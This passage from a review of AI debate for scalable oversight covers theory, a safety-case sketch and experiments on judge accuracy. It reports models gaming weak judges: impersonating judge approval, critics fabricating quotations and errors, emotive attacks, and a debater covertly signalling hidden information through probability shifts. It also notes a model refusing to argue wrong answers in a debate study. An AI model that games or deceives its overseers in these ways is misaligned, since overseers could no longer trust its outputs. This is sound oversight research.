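where Φ is its success in the debate, Ψ is its success in some other aim, and λ is how much it cares about that aim. When many arguments would win, the debater can choose the one that best serves the other aim at no cost.

In the noisy version of doubly efficient debate, Alice can signal a hidden yes-or-no fact by shifting every probability she reports slightly up for yes and slightly down for no. As long as the shift, Δ, is less than 1/(16d), her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the disputed computation outputs yes. The information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the judge's record of the debate could reveal the whole fact.

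With K = 1, the largest safe shift is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem then guarantees a substantial leak only after about 5.8 million steps, so this channel is narrow. A debater using ordinary language has much more freedom to choose which facts to mention, in what order and with what emphasis, but the theorem doesn't measure how much a judge would learn from those choices.

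Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy, letting Bob also object to Alice's average error over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, while a constant shift remains, so the check can detect a shift of 1/(d√W). At W = 256, this equals the 1/(16d) shift that Alice could previously make without being caught. The judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only persistent shifts in the reported figures, not the choice of evidence in the bridge example.

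### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate and continue training it while it worked. The argument rests on four claims:

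- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent won't become much less honest during use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The first claim depends on training. Irving and colleagues describe how training could fail if both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. A debater that starts lying again would then win. An agent might also never try the strategies that would teach it to play well, so Buhl and colleagues need some guarantee that training explores enough of them.

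The theory of debate applies to the second claim, which fails if a dishonest agent can win with obfuscated arguments or by leading the dispute to a question the judge reliably gets wrong. The third claim requires people to keep supplying good judgments after release, when the agent may be working on problems they have never seen.

The fourth claim means that not every verdict has to be right, which fits the average-case guarantee of prover-estimator debate. The claim also limits where the safety case applies. A few false results among thousands may do little harm if other researchers repeat the important experiments, but an agent that could do serious damage with a single action would need a stronger guarantee.

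## When does debate improve a judge's accuracy in experiments?

The theorems about debate assume debaters who play well and a judge who can check the final step. Experiments use current models and real people, and measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict. Nobody trained the debaters in the following experiments on the judge's verdicts, so they couldn't learn which mistakes a judge tends to make. Even so, the results range from a gain in accuracy of 16 percentage points to a loss of 25. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the judge could see or already knew before the debate began.

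### Stories the judge could not read

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the hard questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with debates in which only the debaters could read the story. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and Khan's group found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts.

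The debaters could back their claims with verified quotations from the story. Suppose the question is whether a character knew about a theft, and one line shows her hiding the stolen key. The honest debater quotes the line, while a lone consultant defending the wrong answer leaves it out. Debate helps here because each side has a reason to search the story for evidence, and because the judge can understand the evidence as well as anyone once a debater quotes it.

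Debate helped less when judges could read the story themselves. In 2024, Kenton and others tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

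Hiding a story from a judge is therefore a poor model of overseeing a superhuman system. A person overseeing such a system may see every line of its work and still not understand it.

### Coding questions for people who cannot program

Researchers at New York University tried to create a real gap in expertise by using non-programmers as judges. The judges saw a short piece of code with an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. Either two models argued for different outputs (debate) or a single model argued for one of them (consultancy), and the judges could also search the web. In each of two pilots, five judges completed a total of 10 debates and 10 consultancies.

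They then abandoned the project, because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. On easy questions, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue competently for the wrong output. On harder ones, they made too many mistakes whichever side they argued. Claude 3 Opus also refused to take part if the instructions hinted at deception. The judges did well even in consultancy, so debate had little deception to correct.

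The researchers did not count this as evidence against debate, which seems right, since the experiment never created the problem that debate is supposed to solve. Favourable results have the same limitation, because a judge who can spot a clumsy liar may still be fooled by a more skilled one.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided that difficulty by not asking any model to lie. A proposer writes a solution to a problem and argues for it. A critic reads the solution, states whether it agrees, and argues for that view. After two rounds, a weaker model reads the problem, the solution and all the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic.

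The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Both sets have known correct answers, so the researchers could score every verdict.

Plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything, so Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect",

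F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of times the judge gives that verdict rightly, b the number of times the judge gives it wrongly, and c the number of times the judge should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves everything gets 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. They also reviewed samples of the transcripts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself or only summarised what the debaters said. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

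| Debater and judge | Task | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
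| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. If debate made no difference, a gap as large as each of these gains would appear in at most about 3 in 1,000 experiments (p ≤ 0.003). The last two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23 and 0.93), although samples of this size could have missed a real gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

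Where debate helped, the rate at which the judge approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which it rejected correct ones hardly changed. Wrong approvals are the more harmful of the two errors in training.

The gain from debate depends partly on the judge's instructions. The first judge in the table was told to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. With a simpler prompt, it did better in consultancy and about as well in debate, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

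### The two conditions

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

The first condition requires the critic to be better than the judge at checking solutions. It is not enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them. That was true in all five pairings, where models that solved 60% to 74% of the tasks correctly assessed 76% to 91% of solutions, yet debate failed in two of them. In those two, the critic's checking score was slightly below the judge's (the gpt-oss pairing) or less than a point above it (the smaller Qwen pairing), so the judge had little or nothing to gain from the critic's arguments.

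The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. In the successful pairings, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a judge who copied the critic's opinion without checking it would have done about as well. Checking would matter more with a critic that is sometimes dishonest, but these critics were free to give their own opinions.

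Another test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the 35B judge in the first pairing with a model as large as the debaters, the judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81. In debate, the score was about 0.83 or 0.84 with either judge, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With a good critic, the weaker judge performed slightly better than the stronger judge did without one, but its accuracy then depended on the critic's accuracy.

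Elasky and colleagues derived their rule from only five pairings, the same five that it explains. The three successes also involved the most capable models, so general capability could account for some of the pattern. The researchers present the rule as a hypothesis and suggest that developers test it on their own tasks before relying on debate.

### One critique gave most of the benefit

In the experiment, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement scored as well as judges who saw the full debate, and the two versions produced the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In the theory of debate, debaters reduce the judge's work by narrowing their dispute over many rounds, but the experiment did not find this effect.

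A likely reason is that a single objection can settle a dispute in these tasks. To show that a program is wrong, the critic names an input on which it fails, and the judge works through that case. For a puzzle, the critic points to a grid that the proposed rule gets wrong. Later rounds might matter more in disputes that no single example can settle, but this experiment included none.

Giving the judge more text alone did not help. In a preliminary test on the two Qwen pairings, a second consultant wrote and defended its own solution. The larger judge's score rose by 2 points, which could be due to chance, and the smaller judge's fell by almost 6.

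### People as judges

Elasky and colleagues used only models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges on questions about little-known science and technology. Each question paired a true statement with a false one. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country had supported exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable.

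In debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In consultancy, one copy argued for either the true or the false statement, and the judge could ask it questions. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, and each took part in only one session. They chose a statement beforehand and again at the end, and said how confident they were each time.

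Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of comparisons). Among the 80 in consultancy, it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The two groups started 10 points apart, which complicates the comparison. The debate group began below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its gain could have come from people changing their minds at random. The individual changes suggest that there was more to it:

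| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People in the consultancy condition changed their minds about equally often whether their original answer was right or wrong, as you would expect if they followed the consultant without being able to tell whether it was right. People who read a debate were over three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one.

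The final scores are less impressive. The gap between 57.6% and 48.8% is about 9 points, which is within the margin of error of about 15 points either way for groups this small. People who read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate. After debates, confident verdicts were more often right. In a larger sample that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of 85 or more. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but in this sample that would have meant discarding nearly three-quarters of all verdicts.

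Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question that the debate had not covered. In a group of 89 people, accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the new one. The 58.4% figure is close to that of the main debate group, but is not reliably better than guessing.

### Models as judges

The same debates had mixed effects on eight language models. The table compares the human result with results from the models when the researchers had not told the models what to believe.

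| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

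The contrast that the paper's title suggests between people and models is hard to draw because they started with different error rates. People initially got 59% of the questions wrong, and the models between 7% and 32%. Gemini 3 Flash could not have gained 16 points, because it started with only 7% wrong. Debate removed 28% of the initial errors for people, 37% for GPT-5.2 and 43% for Gemini 3 Flash, although the last figure rests on only six corrected answers.

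High starting scores don't explain why other models became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 answered most questions correctly before the debate, but the debater defending the false statement switched more of its answers from right to wrong than the other debater switched from wrong to right. Its accuracy also fell in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Six of the eight models were less accurate after the debate than before it, although only Gemma's drop was statistically significant. Every model in the table was more accurate before reading anything than people were after a debate.

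Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing the judge models to hold a true belief about the general topic half the time and a false one the other half. This lowered the five larger models' accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%. After the debate, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but barely changed for the other three.

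Those averages resemble the human one but are made up differently. With debate, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 91% to 93% when its belief was true and from 13% to 8% when it was false. People whose general belief was true went from 62% to 70%, and those whose belief was false went from 20% to 44%. The people with false beliefs were mostly unsure and could learn from the debate. The models were partly following instructions, which told them both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if they met strong reasons. Carro and colleagues accept that some of the results may reflect how each model handled those conflicting instructions.

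*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared people and models on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, which participants were likely to know more about. Debate also improved people's accuracy in that study, but by less, and their accuracy was higher to begin with. The results for models differed between the two studies. In Rahman's experiment, models playing people with particular backgrounds were more accurate than either real people or models without an assigned role. In Carro's, models with assigned beliefs ended up about as accurate as people. Carro and colleagues suggest that the assigned beliefs may have overridden the models' own knowledge more in one study than in the other.

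### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of people. They sorted 216 participants, who had each judged alone, into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

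Most of this improvement came from the debate, not the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right between 54% and 63% of the time after a debate, so a vote among three was at best slightly better than a single good judge. Discussing the question in groups after reading the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

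Discussion did more harm among identical models. The researchers put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and instructed two to hold one belief and the third to hold the other. When the panel had to reach a consensus, group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority.

In three-judge panels that did not have to agree, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. This difference could be due to chance, but the results don't show that pressure to conform moved judges towards the right answer.

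A mixed panel of seven judges drawn from five models improved its accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion (p = 0.006), while a panel of seven copies of Claude went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed judges also had different demographic profiles in their instructions, so it isn't clear whether the models or the profiles made the difference. Enlarging a panel from three to seven judges had no reliable effect, which fits the earlier calculation that more votes can't remove a shared misconception.

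### Cooperation instead of debate

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two advisers try to agree on an answer. In each round, each adviser reads the other's argument, looks for the premise or step on which they differ (the crux), and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer. In the debate version, neither adviser may change sides.

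The researchers collected 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The adviser pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
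| Cooperation | 62.1% |
| The better adviser alone | 64.6% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, advisers and question set, judges were more accurate when the advisers cooperated than when they debated. With debate, judges on average did no better than the 50% they would have scored by picking one of the two answers at random.

Jiang and colleagues explain the difference with a simple formula. If q is the judge's chance of picking the right side when the advisers still disagree, then

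accuracy ≈ P(advisers agree on the right answer) + q × P(advisers still disagree).

In debate, the advisers never agree, so accuracy equals q, the probability that the judge picks the right answer when the advisers disagree. For a weak judge, q is about one half. In cooperation, the advisers agreed about 98% of the time, so raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 would add less than one percentage point to accuracy, and the choice of judge hardly matters.

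The judge's behaviour fits this account, as GPT-4o-mini accepted the advisers' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, including those where that answer was wrong. Cooperation reduces dependence on a weak judge by leaving the decision to the advisers.

Following the better adviser would have been slightly more accurate still, but an overseer would need to know which one was better. To test whether cooperation merely let the better adviser win, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on questions chosen so that each adviser was right about half the time. Always following the same adviser would then score about 50%, while cooperation averaged about 59% across the 12 combinations and debate about 42%. Cooperation therefore helped identify correct answers to some extent, though not on the hardest set, Humanity's Last Exam, where it averaged about 43%.

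The advisers usually reported high confidence whether they settled on the right answer or the wrong one, so their confidence was little help in detecting a wrong agreement. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 0.75 and measured its squared distance from the outcome, which was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An adviser who always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The actual averages were 0.07 to 0.14 when an adviser kept or adopted the right answer, and 0.41 to 0.55 when it kept or adopted the wrong one.

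Debate worked better than cooperation with stronger judges. In a comparison that included GPT-4, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each question set, but debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. A better judge can learn something from a dispute, and cooperation removes the dispute. The comparison used one pair of advisers and three judges, so it is uncertain exactly how strong a judge must be for debate to be the better choice.

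Cooperation also depends on honest advisers. If one tried to mislead the judge, it would only have to persuade the other adviser, because the judge accepts almost any agreement. The test left out questions on which both advisers started with the same wrong answer. On those questions, they would have had nothing to discuss, and the judge would have had no sign of an error.

### How weak can the judge be?

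A judge doesn't need to be able to solve a task to benefit from debate about it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one in eight puzzles, yet it gained as much from debate as judges that could solve far more of their tasks. It could check an objection to a proposed rule when given both. This agrees with the theory of debate, in which the judge only has to settle the last step.

A judge's accuracy depends on the questions as well as the judge. In Jiang's debates between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-4o-mini as judge was right 69% of the time on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it was right only 33% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the two answers at random.

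The smallest models in Carro's study often failed as judges because they largely chose whichever argument they read first. Gemma 3 4B was right in 68% of debates when the true argument came first and in 27% when it came second. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83% and 42%. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders, which reveals the bias but doesn't improve the judge.

People may be further behind the debaters than any of these models, and they still benefited. But they were judging short, plain-English exchanges about facts, and the NYU group's attempt to test them on work they couldn't understand didn't get far enough to show whether debate helps there. Carro's debates also relied on a model trained to be truthful to argue the false side, and the researchers had to require it to keep a consistent position so that it wouldn't drift towards its opponent's.

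A judge can also be too strong for debate to be worth the extra effort, as the larger Qwen judge nearly was. Debate is useful when the judge can follow an objection but wouldn't have noticed the fault without it. As the debaters improve, a judge who stays the same becomes less able to follow their objections.

Developers can detect part of that movement without knowing any right answers. If a judge's verdict changes when the two arguments swap places, the judge is not deciding on their content. For Gemma, this must have happened in at least 40% of debates. But a judge can also give the same wrong verdict in both orders. To find out whether the critic knows more than the judge, or whether the judge's verdicts are accurate, developers need questions that have known answers and are as hard as the real ones.

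## What happens when models are trained against a weaker judge?

Unlike the debaters in those experiments, a model that trains on a judge's verdicts can learn which mistakes the judge overlooks.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of ordinary wrong solutions but only 10% of those that cite an impressive theorem. At first, 5% of wrong solutions use this trick, so the judge catches 86% of wrong solutions overall. Training rewards the trick, and by the time 80% of wrong solutions use it, the judge catches only 26%, even though it is as good as before at judging each kind.

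Human judges have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training on human feedback could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. Debate might prevent this, because an opponent has a reason to expose misleading arguments. But the opponent is also trained on the judge's verdicts, so it may learn to mislead the judge too.

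### Training a generator and a critic together

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested training against a weaker judge at Google DeepMind, using competition mathematics. A generator wrote a solution, a critic argued against it, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. The generator and the critic were the same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions for each role, so training in either role changed both. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training. Working alone, it solved 67% of the validation problems, which the researchers had kept out of training. The generator began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

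The generator's reward is the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. The game is therefore constant-sum, so each player can gain only at the other's expense. Both players reason in private before they write, and the judge reads only what they show it.

About half of the training examples are for solving and half are for criticism. The procedure works out how much a turn contributed by keeping the earlier turns fixed, generating several versions of that turn and playing each one to the end. After training, developers keep only the generator's first solution. The critic is there to make the reward more accurate.

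Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the baseline, the judge read the generator's solution without a critique. In the other, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, which gave an approximate upper limit on performance. The baseline and debate runs used the correct answers only to measure progress, never as a reward.

### Measuring the judge's decline

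The reward can't reveal a failing judge, because it rises both when solutions improve and when the judge approves more bad ones. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN is the number of incorrect ones it rejects, FP is the number of incorrect ones it accepts, and FN is the number of correct ones it rejects. A judge that is always right scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

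Take 100 solutions, of which 70 are right:

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward for the generator | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| The generator has learned to fool the judge | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| The critic has learned to fool the judge | 20 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

In the second row, the reward is much higher, but the solutions are no better. In the third, the judge instead rejects most of the good solutions. MCC falls in both cases, so it detects reward hacking by either player.

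### What debate prevented

In the baseline, MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then dropped while the reward kept rising. With a critic, MCC held up much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the upper limit, a performance gap recovered of about 45%.

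This percentage is uncertain because the upper limit comes from a single training run. If the upper limit were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they note that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

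Comparing peaks also leaves out debate's larger benefit, which is that accuracy stays up. This matters more than a peak two points higher because, as with a student that trains on weak labels, nobody can find the peak without correct answers. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training went into solving and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable.

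The baseline generator's tricks were crude. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters, one at a time, to the top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top letter. The task was to count the possible orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch, given that letter 8 is already done. The generator answered 128, counting each possible set of leftover letters once. The correct total is 704, because letter 9 may already be done or may arrive partway through the afternoon. The judge accepted the generator's solution, which was padded with approving remarks in the names of the judge and the critic, including "Bob can't find flaws", although this version of the experiment had no critic.

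About 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation 30% of the way through the generator's training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. With a critic present, the generator didn't develop the same habits, though it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

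Learning to fool the judge also carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did. A model trained on correct answers does much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference was far smaller when the judge's verdicts were the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one problem works on most others, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few tasks where the judge is easy to fool could affect how a model behaves on many more.

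Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. Making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after that peak.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Reward hacking began sooner. A critique helped, and letting the generator reply to the critique helped more. Training against the weakened judge with a critique and a rebuttal produced a generator almost as accurate as training against the standard judge with a critique alone. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal did not help the standard judge.

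An extra turn therefore seems most useful when the judge can't check the work unaided. In those turns, the critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the generator had misread the question, and the generator replied with accusations in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence for longer debates.

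### The critic can fool the judge too

These results depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. They expect critics to exploit the judge in such training unless the developer restricts the players.

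The rules favour the critic. It sees the solution before it writes and can tailor its attack, while the generator has to prepare for any attack in advance. The critic also earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct. In one version, the critic had instructions to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training, but rarely by the end.

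Rewards also overrode instructions in the generator, with better results. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it soon went back to solving the problems correctly because that was an easier way to win. But a critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, because this worked. Telling a model to deceive is a mild test, and a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct.

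The word limit stopped the critic from dominating, and accuracy was similar at all three lengths. But the limit also restricts what an honest critic can explain. In 50 words, a critic can name an input that breaks a program, but it can hardly show why a research plan won't answer its question. The judge will therefore never get an explanation it can follow for some of the faults the critic finds. A looser limit may not be safe with this judge, because at 150 words critics were already using bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game.

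A better-informed critic wouldn't necessarily solve this. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained the critic using correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may be too inconsistent to learn from, or the critic's arguments may change them too rarely.

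### Why other experiments came out differently

Three other teams have studied what happens when debaters improve at winning. Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a training experiment much like DeepMind's. Gould and others at the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated the effect of training without changing any model's weights. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used an older design in which each debater defends an assigned answer.

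| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Tasks | How the debaters improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Hard competition mathematics | Reinforcement learning |
| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.1 8B | Easier competition mathematics | Reinforcement learning |
| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.6-35B | Code, grid puzzles, formal proofs | Picking the best of many samples |
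| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 Turbo, tuned on human verdicts | Stories hidden from the judge | Training on pairs of better and worse speeches |

In Wells's experiment, the generator's accuracy rose while the judge got worse. The critic learned to criticize every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longest version, the critic sometimes called the solution correct in its first turn, then attacked it in its last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

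A generator can still learn from a judge that rejects most correct solutions, because training reinforces the attempts that get more reward than the others. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded. If it accepts almost nothing, correct and wrong solutions get almost the same reward, and the generator has almost nothing to learn from. This may be why accuracy held up in Wells's experiment even though the critic succeeded, but collapsed in DeepMind's early experiments.

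Kenton and colleagues offer another reason for the difference. Wells's model could already solve most of its problems, so the researchers weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words. Part of its later improvement may therefore have come from recovering an ability it already had. Wells's critic was also allowed to write much more than DeepMind's. Wells's team reported one set of runs from a single random starting point, so chance could also explain some of the pattern.

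Arcadia's method starts with 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge scores the outcomes. A "best-of-10" generator draws ten solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one the judge rates highest. If the N solutions have ranks from 1 (lowest) to N (highest), the chance that best-of-n picks the one with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

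With N = 50 and n = 10, the judge's favourite is selected 18% of the time, compared with 2% in a random draw. A larger n simulates more training. The critic can select the most damaging critiques in the same way.

On programming problems, the selected solutions were less accurate than random ones when the judge had no critique to read. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by 20 points. Adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate overall. Adding a rebuttal helped further on code and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

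This seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary finding that a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, which led Kenton and colleagues to conclude that the critic has to train alongside the generator. Both results could be right, because a frozen critic has fixed blind spots that a generator can learn with enough training, just as it learns the judge's. Choosing the best of ten or twenty samples may be too weak a form of selection for this to happen. Arcadia Alignment raises a similar possibility and doesn't consider its result conclusive, since its main tests used only 28 questions and the estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger.

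One of its examples also shows that a critique can convince the judge despite containing an error. A program had to work out how long a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. For three points in a row, with the walk starting in the middle, the program's formula gave 6 steps. The critic said the true average was 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. The correct average is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The critic was right to reject the program, but the judge missed the error in the critic's counterexample.

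Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. Training a lone consultant brought no such gain. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' success also carried over almost perfectly to a second judge they had never trained against. The consultants' success carried over much less, apparently because they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

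This design gave debaters fewer openings to exploit the judge. They spoke simultaneously, so neither had the last word, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. The judge was also a stronger model than the debaters and was "weaker" only because it couldn't read the story. Debates with a single turn gave equally accurate verdicts, so rebuttal played little part. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment can't show whether training leads a model to give better ones.

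### Would updating the judge help?

A developer could retrain the judge whenever the generator finds a new way to fool it. Arnesen and colleagues made a similar correction before training began. Their untrained judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Tuning the judge on human verdicts removed that one bias. None of the four experiments updated the judge during training, so they can't show whether retraining it would work better than adding a critic.

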